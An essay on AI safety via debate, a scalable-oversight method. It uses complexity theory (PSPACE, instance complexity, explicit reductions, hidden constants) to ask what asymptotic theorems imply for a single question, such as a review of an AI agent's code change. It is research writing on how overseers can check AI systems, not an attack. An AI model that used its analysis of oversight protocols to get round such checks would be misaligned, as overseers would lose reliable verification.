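# What asymptotic theorems about AI debate say about questions of a fixed size

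## Debate, complexity classes and the theorem that joins them

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a method of scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems correct feedback on tasks that people cannot evaluate efficiently. Two AI systems, both trained to win, argue about a question in front of a weaker human judge, who picks the winner. If a capable opponent can always expose a lie, the winning policy is to tell the truth, and the judge gets correct answers to questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

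Part of the case for debate is mathematical and comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. One of its lessons is that a weak judge who hears two strong, opposed parties can settle much harder problems than the same judge working alone. The theorems behind that lesson describe how the time or memory needed grows as questions get longer. Someone who wants to use debate has a question of a particular length, and it is not obvious what they can conclude about it from such a theorem.

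### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training, users can read only the opening answers.

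Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bob had already countered Alaska well enough with Bali.

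All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too big to show to a person, and a debate follows one path down it. When both debaters are strong, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move. This inference depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but complexity theory can prove a version of it in an idealised setting.

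### Problems, growth rates and three classes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses "problem" to mean an infinite set of questions of one kind. For example, "Do these two whole numbers share a divisor greater than 1?" is a problem, and "Do 252 and 105 share a divisor greater than 1?" is one question in it, called an instance. Theorists usually identify a yes-or-no problem with the set of inputs whose correct answer is yes, and they call that set a language, written L. The size n of a question is the length of its input in bits. The number one million has size 20 because it has 20 binary digits.

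An algorithm for a problem has to answer every question in the problem. Euclid's algorithm does this for common divisors. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. Dividing 252 by 105 leaves 42, dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves nothing, so the largest common divisor is 21 and the answer is yes. The algorithm never needs more than about five divisions per decimal digit of the smaller number, so two 100-digit numbers need at most 500.

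Theorists compare algorithms using big-O notation. A cost g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are a constant c and a threshold n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, an algorithm that takes 3n² + 500n steps runs in time O(n²), because the number of steps is less than 4n² once n passes 500. The notation leaves out the factor 4, called the hidden constant, and gives no information about costs below the threshold. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its cost is O(nᵏ) for some fixed k. P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm, and it includes finding common divisors.

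NP is the class of problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In satisfiability, the standard example, the input is a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes it true. For "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", one certificate is "a true, b false", which can be checked by plugging in the values. Finding a certificate seems much harder than checking one. Sixty variables have more than 10¹⁸ possible settings, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. The definition doesn't require a short certificate when the answer is no, and showing that no setting works seems to require an argument about all of them.

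PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Its standard example extends satisfiability by marking each variable "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). The formula ∀a ∃b (a or b) is true, because whatever value a takes, b can be true. The formula ∀a ∃b ∀c ((a or b) and c) is false, because c might be false. An algorithm can settle any such formula by trying both values of each variable in turn and reusing the same memory for every trial, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables, while its running time doubles with each added variable. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in 1973 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time translation can turn any question from any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula with the same answer.

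Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Complexity theorists expect both inclusions to be strict, and the debate theorem is interesting only if they are. If P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve every problem in PSPACE without debaters.

### From a lone judge to alternating moves

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes statements as input and returns yes or no. They then ask which problems H can solve as it gets more help. In the table, q is the question and x, y and so on are the debaters' statements.

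| Moves by debaters | Condition for the answer yes | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| a fixed number k | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₖP | k-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games with a variable number of rounds |

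With no debaters, the judge answers alone, and a system trained on those answers can at best reproduce them. When one system proposes and the judge checks, the judge can supervise work that the judge could not do. For example, a person who cannot steer a robot through a backflip can still tell whether it landed one.

The third row adds an opponent. Alice picks x to make the judge say yes, then Bob picks y to make the judge say no. Alice can force a win exactly when some x makes the judge say yes whatever y Bob picks. The vacation question is an example. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one without the judge looking at the full list. Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if there is one, so Alice wins only if she names the best.

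Bob's objection may have a flaw that only Alice can point out, and her reply may have one too. Each further move adds a quantifier. If the number of moves doesn't depend on the length of the question, debate reaches one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number can grow polynomially with that length, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states the last row precisely. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps answers every question of L correctly.

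The proof uses the fact that quantified formulas are complete for PSPACE. For any problem in PSPACE, there is therefore a polynomial-time H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) holds, with a number of quantifiers polynomial in the length of q. Each ∃ corresponds to a move by Alice and each ∀ to a move by Bob. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening move that leaves her a winning reply to every move Bob makes. If it is false, negating it swaps every quantifier, so Bob has the winning replies. The debater with the correct answer can therefore always force a win, and the judge only has to run H once, on the finished transcript.

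The false formula above, ∀a ∃b ∀c ((a or b) and c), shows why the assumption of optimal play matters. Bob chooses a, Alice chooses b, and Bob chooses c. If Bob sets c to false, he wins, and the judge has checked only one of the eight combinations of values. But if Alice sets b to true and Bob carelessly sets c to true, the formula is true for those values, so Alice wins and the judge accepts a false claim without making a mistake.

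Most of the mathematics is in the completeness result, which the proof takes from Michael Sipser's textbook. The result can be explained as a debate about a computer with s bits of memory. The computer has about 2ˢ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must be stuck in a loop. Alice and Bob therefore debate whether it gets from its starting state to "yes" within about 2ˢ steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice does the same at the midpoint of that half, and after about s rounds the judge has a single step left to check. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle a dispute over how many primes lie below a given number.

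The underlying mathematics is older than AI debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of unlimited provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to the alternating Turing machines that Chandra and co-authors described in 1981. The new idea in 2018 was to use complexity classes as a measure of methods for training AI. Others adopted this measure, and *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* catalogues such methods by the class each can reach under optimal play.

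Irving and his co-authors call these complexity-class arguments "analogies only". Their theorem lets one choose the judge to suit the problem, but real human judges can't be tailored in this way. It also assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. They do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude more narrowly that, in principle, the strength of the models and our ability to train them set the limit, rather than the judge's feedback.

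Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, also point out that a winning strategy can exist without a debater being able to find or learn it. They also think that no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, they suggest, it has learned something about the questions that arise in nature. This is a good objection to reading Theorem 1 as a forecast of what AI will do. It does not affect the conditional claim about the judge, which assumes strong debaters. But it makes it less clear how much of a guarantee about every question in a problem carries over to debaters who are good only at the questions that tend to come up.

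### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 model, the human is the algorithm H. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) separates the two. Its judge is a mechanical procedure that can consult a human, and it models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a short string of bits encoding one small question and returns yes or no in a single step. The oracle can also be random, with each reply drawn independently, because people do not always answer the same question the same way.

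The debaters can also query the oracle. A debater's query represents the model's prediction, based on its training, of what a person would say, while a judge's query represents a person actually answering. Only the judge's queries take up anyone's time, so counting them measures how much human time a debate requires.

The oracle also helps to explain why debate needs two debaters. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge, who asks random questions, of the correct answer to any PSPACE question. Bob is still needed because results like Shamir's apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, and nobody has one for "a person would endorse this step". Once the computation may consult a black box, the equality between single-prover proofs and PSPACE fails. Competing debaters can still convince the judge of the correct answer, because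 the judge can put the one disputed step to the black box without knowing how it works. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box in this way.

A debate protocol works if it meets two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. *Completeness* c means that when the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to say yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* s means that when the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a yes to at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c > 1/2 and s < 1/2, and it allows the dishonest side unlimited computation. Without randomness, c is 1 and s is 0. With randomness, repeating the debate can reduce the chance of a wrong verdict. If c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, a majority vote over eleven independent debates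 cuts that chance from one in three to about one in eight.

Researchers have since designed other protocols. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate. It describes every protocol so far as insufficient in some way but still ranks debate among the most promising candidates for scalable oversight.

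The guarantees for all of these protocols cover a whole problem, and the resources they require are given as functions of n. But someone may have only one question, such as whether a particular program of forty thousand lines contains a backdoor. Any single question belongs trivially to every complexity class, so it is unclear what this person can infer from a theorem about PSPACE about the verdict in their debate. If they can infer something, they still need to know how many rounds and human judgements, and how much debater computation and training signal, a debate would require at that length. In February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) said that earlier work had established what debate can solve in principle but had not yet analysed how much human oversight it needs in practice.

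## A single question and the family it belongs to

Any single yes-or-no question is in P, NP, PSPACE and every other complexity class that allows at least constant time. For example, the question might be whether a particular program contains a backdoor. One very short program ignores its input and prints "yes", and another ignores its input and prints "no". The question has a correct answer, so one of these two short programs gives it in constant time.

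The same argument works for any finite number of questions. A program can contain a table of the questions and their answers, look up the input and print its answer. If no question in the table is longer than m bits, the program never needs to read more than m + 1 bits, so its running time has a fixed upper limit. The table can be very large, with more than 2 × 10¹⁸ rows if it covers every question of up to 60 bits, but the length of a program doesn't count towards its running time as a function of n.

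If some finite set of questions were hard for PSPACE, then anyone could solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time by translating each instance into a question from the set and looking up the answer, so P would equal PSPACE. The same reasoning applies to NP. So if the classes differ, as theorists expect, every finite set of questions belongs to all of these classes and is hard for none of them except P. Someone who calls a particular oversight question "NP-hard" must have in mind an infinite problem that contains it.

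The complexity class of an infinite problem also doesn't constrain the answers to the questions people will actually ask. If we arbitrarily change a PSPACE-complete problem's answers to all questions shorter than a billion bits, the problem is still PSPACE-complete, because a table can undo the changes. Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, see this freedom to patch an algorithm with a finite table as the main difficulty in defining what it means for one question to be hard.

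### Chess and the Riemann hypothesis

"Can White force a win from the starting position?" is a single question about chess. The ordinary board also has only finitely many positions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which allows about 2 × 10⁷¹ arrangements. Other details, such as whose turn it is, castling rights and the count for the fifty-move rule, multiply this by less than 100,000. A finite table could therefore list whether the player to move can force a win from each position. This makes ordinary chess a constant-time problem, although no computer could store the table.

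Chess on an n-by-n board is a problem with infinitely many questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as an example of a problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that it is complete for EXP. Because EXP is provably larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. Unlike most claims about hardness, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. But it doesn't show how hard it is to settle the opening position on the ordinary board, because it describes only what happens as boards grow.

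The Riemann hypothesis is a more recent test of the argument. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line, and it governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had been unable to resolve it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

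The program that answers "yes" to the question "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" was already correct in August, as it had been since Riemann made the conjecture in 1859. The proof didn't change the program or make it faster. People learned from the proof to believe this program rather than the one that answers "no", but complexity classes don't measure that knowledge.

People came to know the answer by treating the Riemann hypothesis as one member of a large family of questions. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes a suitable family, which Kurt Gödel proposed in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. The problem is to decide, given a mathematical statement and a number n, whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols in some fixed formal system. A computer could try all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out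 long before it finished. Checking a proof is quick, so the problem is in NP. The Riemann hypothesis, with a large enough n, is one question in a problem of this kind, and Alpöge's file is a certificate for the answer yes.

The certificate convinced people because the method of checking it was general. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the file was the one already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert export of the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. That guarantee covers every proof anyone might submit, so it covers this one. A "checker" that did nothing but print "valid" for this file would also have been right, but it would have convinced nobody.

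### One judge for every question

The theorem about debate and PSPACE has the same structure as the guarantee for the proof checkers. Write C(J, q) for "optimal debate before judge J ends in the correct verdict on question q". For a problem in PSPACE, the theorem gives

∃J ∀q C(J, q),

meaning that one polynomial-time judge works for every question in the problem. The triviality argument gives only

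∀q ∃J C(J, q),

meaning that each question has some judge that works for it.

An empty debate is enough to prove the weaker statement. For each question q, take a judge who ignores the debaters and announces the correct answer to q. This judge has perfect completeness and soundness on that question. The debate needs no rounds, no human judgements and no computation by the debaters, so it satisfies any upper bound on these quantities. But choosing this judge over one who announces the opposite answer requires already knowing the answer.

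The weaker statement holds even for problems that no algorithm can solve. Turing proved that no single program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Yet any particular program either stops or doesn't, so one of the two constant judges is right about it. Since ∀q ∃J C(J, q) is true of every problem, it can't show which questions debate helps with.

The stronger statement can hold only for problems in PSPACE. If a single polynomial-time judge can settle every question in a problem using debates with polynomially many moves, then a computer can also settle them by searching through all possible debates. It can reuse the same memory for each debate, so the search needs only polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

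Someone with only one question can use the stronger statement, because what holds for every q holds for theirs. Suppose the question is whether some long quantified formula is true, and nobody knows. The judge in the theorem's proof plugs the debaters' chosen values into the formula and evaluates it. People can verify that this judge is right about all formulas under optimal play without knowing whether any particular formula is true, so they can conclude that optimal debate before this judge would give the right answer about theirs. This conclusion is about a judge they can name and inspect, so it isn't empty, even though some constant-time program also outputs the right answer and nobody knows which one.

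Results about what a judge can't do alone don't carry over in this way. A problem is outside P if every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some question. That question can be different for each algorithm, so a given question may be easy. Gasarch (2015), in *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*, similarly cautions that problems may be easier in practice than their classification suggests if the bad inputs don't come up.

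The argument for debate compares what a judge can settle alone (P) with what the same judge can settle with two debaters (PSPACE). Only the second half of this comparison applies to a single question. The theorem can support the claim that a debate would get the question right, given optimal play, but not the claim that the judge needed the debate. The latter claim needs other evidence, such as the failure of competent people to answer the question unaided.

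In an intermediate arrangement, each length n has its own judge, who must be right about every question of that length. Theorists model this with non-uniform advice, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm receives the question along with an advice string that depends only on n and has length polynomial in n. Karp and Lipton introduced the class of problems that such algorithms can solve, called P/poly. In some ways this arrangement describes practice better than a single judge for all lengths does, because people choose and train a judge for questions of roughly the size they face.

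Advice is nontrivial when it is much shorter than the list of answers. There are about 10¹⁸ questions of exactly 60 bits, while advice of length n³ has only 216,000 bits, so in general the advice can't list every answer and has to use some pattern in them. But membership in P/poly guarantees only that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The class even includes some problems that no algorithm can solve. If a problem has only one open question of each length, one bit of advice per length is enough to answer them all, however hard they are. Debate query complexity, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use to count human judgements, is likewise defined for one finite function, and the same judge must work for all of its inputs.

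### Choosing the family

The same question can belong to more than one problem. Gasarch discusses the problem of covering a network with a set of nodes, which means that every link has at least one end in the set. Suppose the question is whether 17 nodes can cover a particular network of 100. If the number 17 stays fixed while the network grows, the problem is in P, because an algorithm can try every set of 17 nodes in O(n¹⁷) time. If the number is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete. The question about the 100-node network belongs to both problems, and in either case trying every set of 17 nodes means checking about 7 × 10¹⁸ sets.

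Chess can change class in the same way. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and anyone who defines chess for larger boards must decide how that limit grows. If it grows polynomially with n, so does the longest possible game, and the problem is in PSPACE. If it grows fast enough, exponentially in the number of squares, the limit stops mattering on large enough boards and the problem is complete for EXP. Both versions can set the limit at fifty for n = 8, so the question about the ordinary board is the same in both. In the PSPACE version, the game can serve as the debate. Alice plays White to show that White can force a win, Bob plays Black, and the judge needs to know only the rules.

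An oversight question leaves even more room for choice. Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a change to the routine that reads incoming requests on a server. A reviewer wants to know whether the changed routine never writes outside the memory reserved for it, whatever the request. The routine has 400 lines, or about 128,000 bits of text. A request has at most 8,000 bits, the routine has another 8,000 bits of working memory, and a timer stops it after a million steps.

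One family consists of questions about routines with a limited running time. The input contains the routine, the maximum length of a request and the maximum number of steps, and every permitted step adds one to the size. The reviewer's question then has a size of about 1.14 million. The problem is in coNP, the class of problems in which every no-answer has a short certificate, which here is a request that triggers the bug. The debate takes a single move. Bob names a request that he thinks triggers the bug, and the judge runs the routine on it for up to a million steps.

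Another family consists of questions about routines with limited memory and no separate limit on time. The timer is then part of the memory and takes up only 20 bits, which is enough to count to a million. The reviewer's question now has size about 144,000, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. After Bob names a request, he and Alice settle what the routine does with it by repeatedly halving the run, as in the proof of the debate theorem. This can take about one round for each bit of memory.

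| | Limited running time | Limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reviewer's question | about 1.14 million | about 144,000 |
| Class of the problem | coNP | PSPACE |
| Moves by the debaters | Bob names a request | Bob names a request, then both halve the run |
| Work for the judge | up to a million steps | one step |
| Rounds of halving, from the bound for the family | none | about 16,000 |
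| Rounds of halving this question needs | none | 20 |

The code and the correct answer are the same in both columns. The guarantees for both debates apply to the question, so the reviewer can use whichever debate takes less work. If a computer can do the judging, the one-move debate is the obvious choice, because the computer can run a million steps in a moment. Halving becomes attractive when each step requires a person's opinion, for example about whether the routine handled part of a request as its users would want, because a person can't realistically give a million opinions. The last two rows show that a bound for a whole family can greatly exceed what one member needs. The figure of 16,000 rounds allows for routines that run for as long as their memory permits, but a timer stops this one sooner.

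An infinite family of questions can still be trivial to answer. Suppose the reviewer keeps the routine fixed and varies only the maximum length of a request. Raising the maximum allows more requests and rules out none, so the answer can switch from "free of the bug" to "not free" at most once. So either a program that compares the maximum with a single number or one that always prints "free" answers every question in the family correctly. But to know which program is right, the reviewer would already have to know whether the routine is free of the bug.

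So the reviewer needs a family whose judge can be written down without knowing the answer. It also helps if the family includes routines that people already understand, some with the bug and some without, so that the reviewer can test the judge on them. The constant judge that always outputs "free" fails this test on any routine with a known bug.

### Measuring the hardness of one question

Complexity theorists have tried to make sense of the hardness of an individual question directly. Ko and colleagues do this by charging for the length of a program as well as its running time. They consider programs that can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and they call a program consistent with a problem A if it never gives a wrong answer to any question in A, though it may often answer "don't know". The instance complexity of a question x, written icᵗ(x : A), is the length of the shortest program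 that

- is consistent with A,
- runs within time t(n) on every input of length n, and
- answers "yes" or "no" on x.

The program that always prints "yes" no longer counts, unless the answer to every question in A is yes, because it would get other questions wrong. A program that recognises x, answers it correctly and prints "don't know" for everything else does count, but it has to contain a description of x. Instance complexity is therefore at most about the length of the shortest program that can print x quickly, which is called the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x and written Kᵗ(x). A question is intrinsically hard if its instance complexity is close to this maximum, so that no fast and reliable program is much shorter than one that stores the question and its answer.

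Satisfiability has many questions that are long but easy in this sense. One example is a formula of a million random clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of variables, some negated, joined by "or". If every clause contains at least one variable that isn't negated, then making all the variables true satisfies the formula. A short program can check for this pattern, answering "yes" when it finds it and "don't know" otherwise. Describing the formula may take millions of bits, but its instance complexity is at most the length of that short program. Tools that look for bugs in code often work similarly, certifying the cases that fit a safe pattern and leaving the rest undecided.

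Ko and colleagues prove that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant bounds the instance complexity of all its questions. If the problem is in P, the length of its polynomial-time algorithm is such a constant. Conversely, if every question has a consistent program of length at most c, an algorithm can run all the consistent programs up to that length on the question, and at least one will answer it correctly. This takes polynomial time because there are only finitely many such programs. The proof doesn't show how to tell which programs are consistent, so even here an algorithm can exist without anyone knowing what it is.

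Some hard problems contain hard questions. Ko and colleagues show that every problem that is hard for exponential time, such as chess on n-by-n boards without a move limit, has infinitely many intrinsically hard questions, up to a constant and a change in the time limit. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) shows that every problem that is complete for exponential time has an exponentially dense set of such questions. *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* (Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan) shows that almost every question in almost every exponential-time problem has nearly the maximum instance complexity, though the problems that interest people are not a random sample.

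Ko and colleagues had conjectured more generally that if no algorithm solves a problem within a given time limit, the problem has infinitely many intrinsically hard questions for that limit. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, refuted one of their conjectures by constructing a problem that no algorithm can solve, although its instance complexity is only logarithmic in the Kolmogorov complexity of its questions. So the difficulty of a problem need not lie in any of its individual questions.

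Instance complexity has a more basic limitation for someone with a single question. Its value depends on the programming language, and changing the language can alter it by a constant. This hardly matters for statements about infinitely many questions, but it can determine the value for one question, because someone can always design a language in which a one-bit program means "answer yes to this question and don't know to all others". Ko and colleagues also suspected that no program can compute instance complexity, but they left this open.

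The measure also gives odd results for questions that are short to state. The Riemann hypothesis and the question about the opening position in chess each fit on one line, so both have low Kolmogorov complexity and therefore low instance complexity. Yet mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The hard part is finding out which short program is correct, and the length of the shortest correct program doesn't measure the difficulty of that search. Instance complexity is still useful for studying which questions a heuristic can handle, and *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) introduced a quantum version to do this. But it isn't a good measure of how badly a reviewer needs help.

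### Theorems as explicit reductions

Cryptographers have faced the same problem, and one of their solutions starts from the limits of human knowledge. A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as 512 bits for the widely used SHA-512. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on collision-resistant hash functions, which are those for which nobody can find a collision.

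A collision-resistant function can't be defined as one for which no efficient program prints a collision, as Rogaway (2007) explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. There are more strings of up to n bits than there are fingerprints of n bits, so at least two of those strings share a fingerprint. A short program with such a pair written into it prints a collision almost at once. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling SHA-512 collision-resistant really means that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows such a program. One of Rogaway's examples was SHA-1, an older function. Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision for it in 2017, but a program that prints their two files would have printed a collision at any time since SHA-1 was designed.

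The usual response is to replace the single function with a family. In the standard definition, someone draws a key at random, the key selects one hash function from the family, and an attacker who learns the key has to find a collision for that function. A single attacking program has to succeed for many keys, so it can't have the answer built in. Rogaway objects that this doesn't describe the functions in use. The US standards agency NIST never indicated that it had picked SHA-1 at random from a family. SHA-1 is one fixed function, and its users want to know whether anyone can find a collision in it.

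Rogaway proposes to keep the single function and change the form of the theorem. Theorems about a system that uses a hash function usually state that if an effective attack on the system exists, so does an effective program for finding collisions. For a fixed hash function this is true but useless, because a collision-finding program always exists. Rogaway instead writes out a procedure that converts any attack on the system into a collision. The theorem then supports the claim that if you know how to break the system, you know how to find a collision. In a stronger version, the procedure only needs to run the attack, so it works even for someone who has a device that carries out the attack but doesn't know how it works.

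His first example is the common practice of signing a message's fingerprint rather than the message. Suppose an attacker sees signatures on several messages and then forges one on a new message. If the new message shares a fingerprint with an old one, the two are a collision, and the procedure prints them. If its fingerprint is new, the attacker has forged a signature in the underlying scheme, which was assumed to be secure. The procedure only adds some bookkeeping to the attack, so the resources it uses are easy to state. The argument works for any hash function, including a single fixed one, and doesn't involve growth rates.

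The same approach works for the reviewer's question about the server. Suppose Bob falsely claims that a certain request triggers the bug. Alice runs the routine on that request, which takes at most a million steps, and records the contents of the memory after each one. Bob has to say what the memory contains halfway through the run. If his description differs from Alice's record, she disputes the first half, and if it matches, she disputes the second. Either way, the disputed stretch begins with a correct description and ends with a false one. After 20 such rounds, a single step is left, and the judge can see that it doesn't produce the memory contents Bob claims. This explicit recipe lets Alice win if she can run the routine, and it doesn't refer to routines of other sizes.

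Bob also has a recipe for winning when he is right, but it doesn't help him find a request that triggers the bug, and there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates. If he already has such a request, he can run the routine on it, describe the memory truthfully whenever he has to, and win. So if Alice says that the routine is free of the bug and wins, the theorem in Rogaway's form supports only the conclusion that Bob did not know of a request that triggers it, provided that the judge checks the last step correctly and Bob plays properly. How much that reassures the reviewer depends on how good Bob is at finding such requests, just as confidence in SHA-512 depends on how hard capable people have tried to break it.

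## What a growth rate leaves open at a given size

The reviewer of the server routine knows how much work a debate about it would take, because the winning strategy has explicit limits. Alice runs the routine for at most a million steps, and 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step. Most theorems in complexity theory give a growth rate instead. Such a bound involves a hidden constant and a threshold, but the proof doesn't have to give either number, and authors often don't work them out.

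Without the constant and the threshold, the bound is compatible with any number of human judgements at a given size. Suppose a debate protocol needs O(n²) judgements, and the reviewer's question has size 1.14 million. If the threshold is two million, the bound doesn't apply to the question. If the threshold is 1 and the constant is a trillion, the bound allows more than 10²⁴ judgements.

A larger constant can also allow a lower threshold, and vice versa. Only finitely many sizes lie below any threshold, so a large enough constant extends the bound to all of them. A theorem that holds for every n may therefore have a huge constant only because a smaller one would fail at a few small sizes.

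### Constants, exponents and thresholds

A growth rate can mislead at a fixed size because it hides a large constant, has a large exponent or applies only above a large input size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of running times that are polynomial but infeasible. A running time of 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n is linear in n, but the constant makes it infeasible even for a one-bit input. A running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ has a constant of 1 but exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps when n is 2.

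A threshold is easier to miss when it falls at a large n. Suppose one algorithm takes n² steps and another takes an exponential number, 2^(0.000001n). At n = 30 million, the exponential algorithm takes about a billion steps and the polynomial one takes 900 trillion. The polynomial algorithm takes fewer steps only once n passes about 51 million. The gap then grows quickly, and at n = 100 million the exponential algorithm takes about 10³⁰ steps and the polynomial one 10¹⁶. Aaronson mentions a more extreme pair, 1.00000001ⁿ and n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The exponential algorithm in this pair takes fewer steps until n is about 31 trillion, and by then each algorithm needs more than 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the polynomial one is never worth running.

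Some published algorithms have thresholds like this. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved that a computer can multiply two n-bit numbers in O(n log n) steps. Their algorithm uses an older method for numbers with fewer than 2^(1729¹²) bits. That exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸, so nobody could write down a number long enough for the new method to apply.

The *crossover size* of two methods is the input size above which the method with slower growth becomes the cheaper one. It has a simple formula when the costs are powers of n. Suppose the old method costs a·nᵖ and the new one costs b·n^q, with q smaller than p. The costs are equal when n^(p−q) = b/a, so the crossover size is

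n* = (b/a)^(1/(p−q)).

The difference between the exponents appears in a denominator inside an exponent, so the crossover size is extremely sensitive to it.

| Old and new exponents | Crossover size if the new constant is 2 times larger | Crossover size if it is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 and 1.9 | 1,024 | 10³⁰ |
| 2 and 1.9992 | 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶ | 10³⁷⁵⁰ |

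At a given size, a large constant factor can cancel the gain from a small fractional drop in the exponent, but it matters much less when the exponent drops by a whole unit.

### A faster method for 3SUM

The last row of the table is a real case, 3SUM, which is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for two others that cancel it, moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. Each search takes about n steps, so the method takes about n² steps. For decades people found only slight improvements, and theorists adopted the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2.

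In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the original version, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

The exponents differ by 0.0008. If the new method's constant factor is twice the old one's, the new method does less work only on lists of more than 2^(1/0.0008) = 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if the constants were equal, it would save less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and about 14% on a list with one number for every atom. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the real constants as "enormous".

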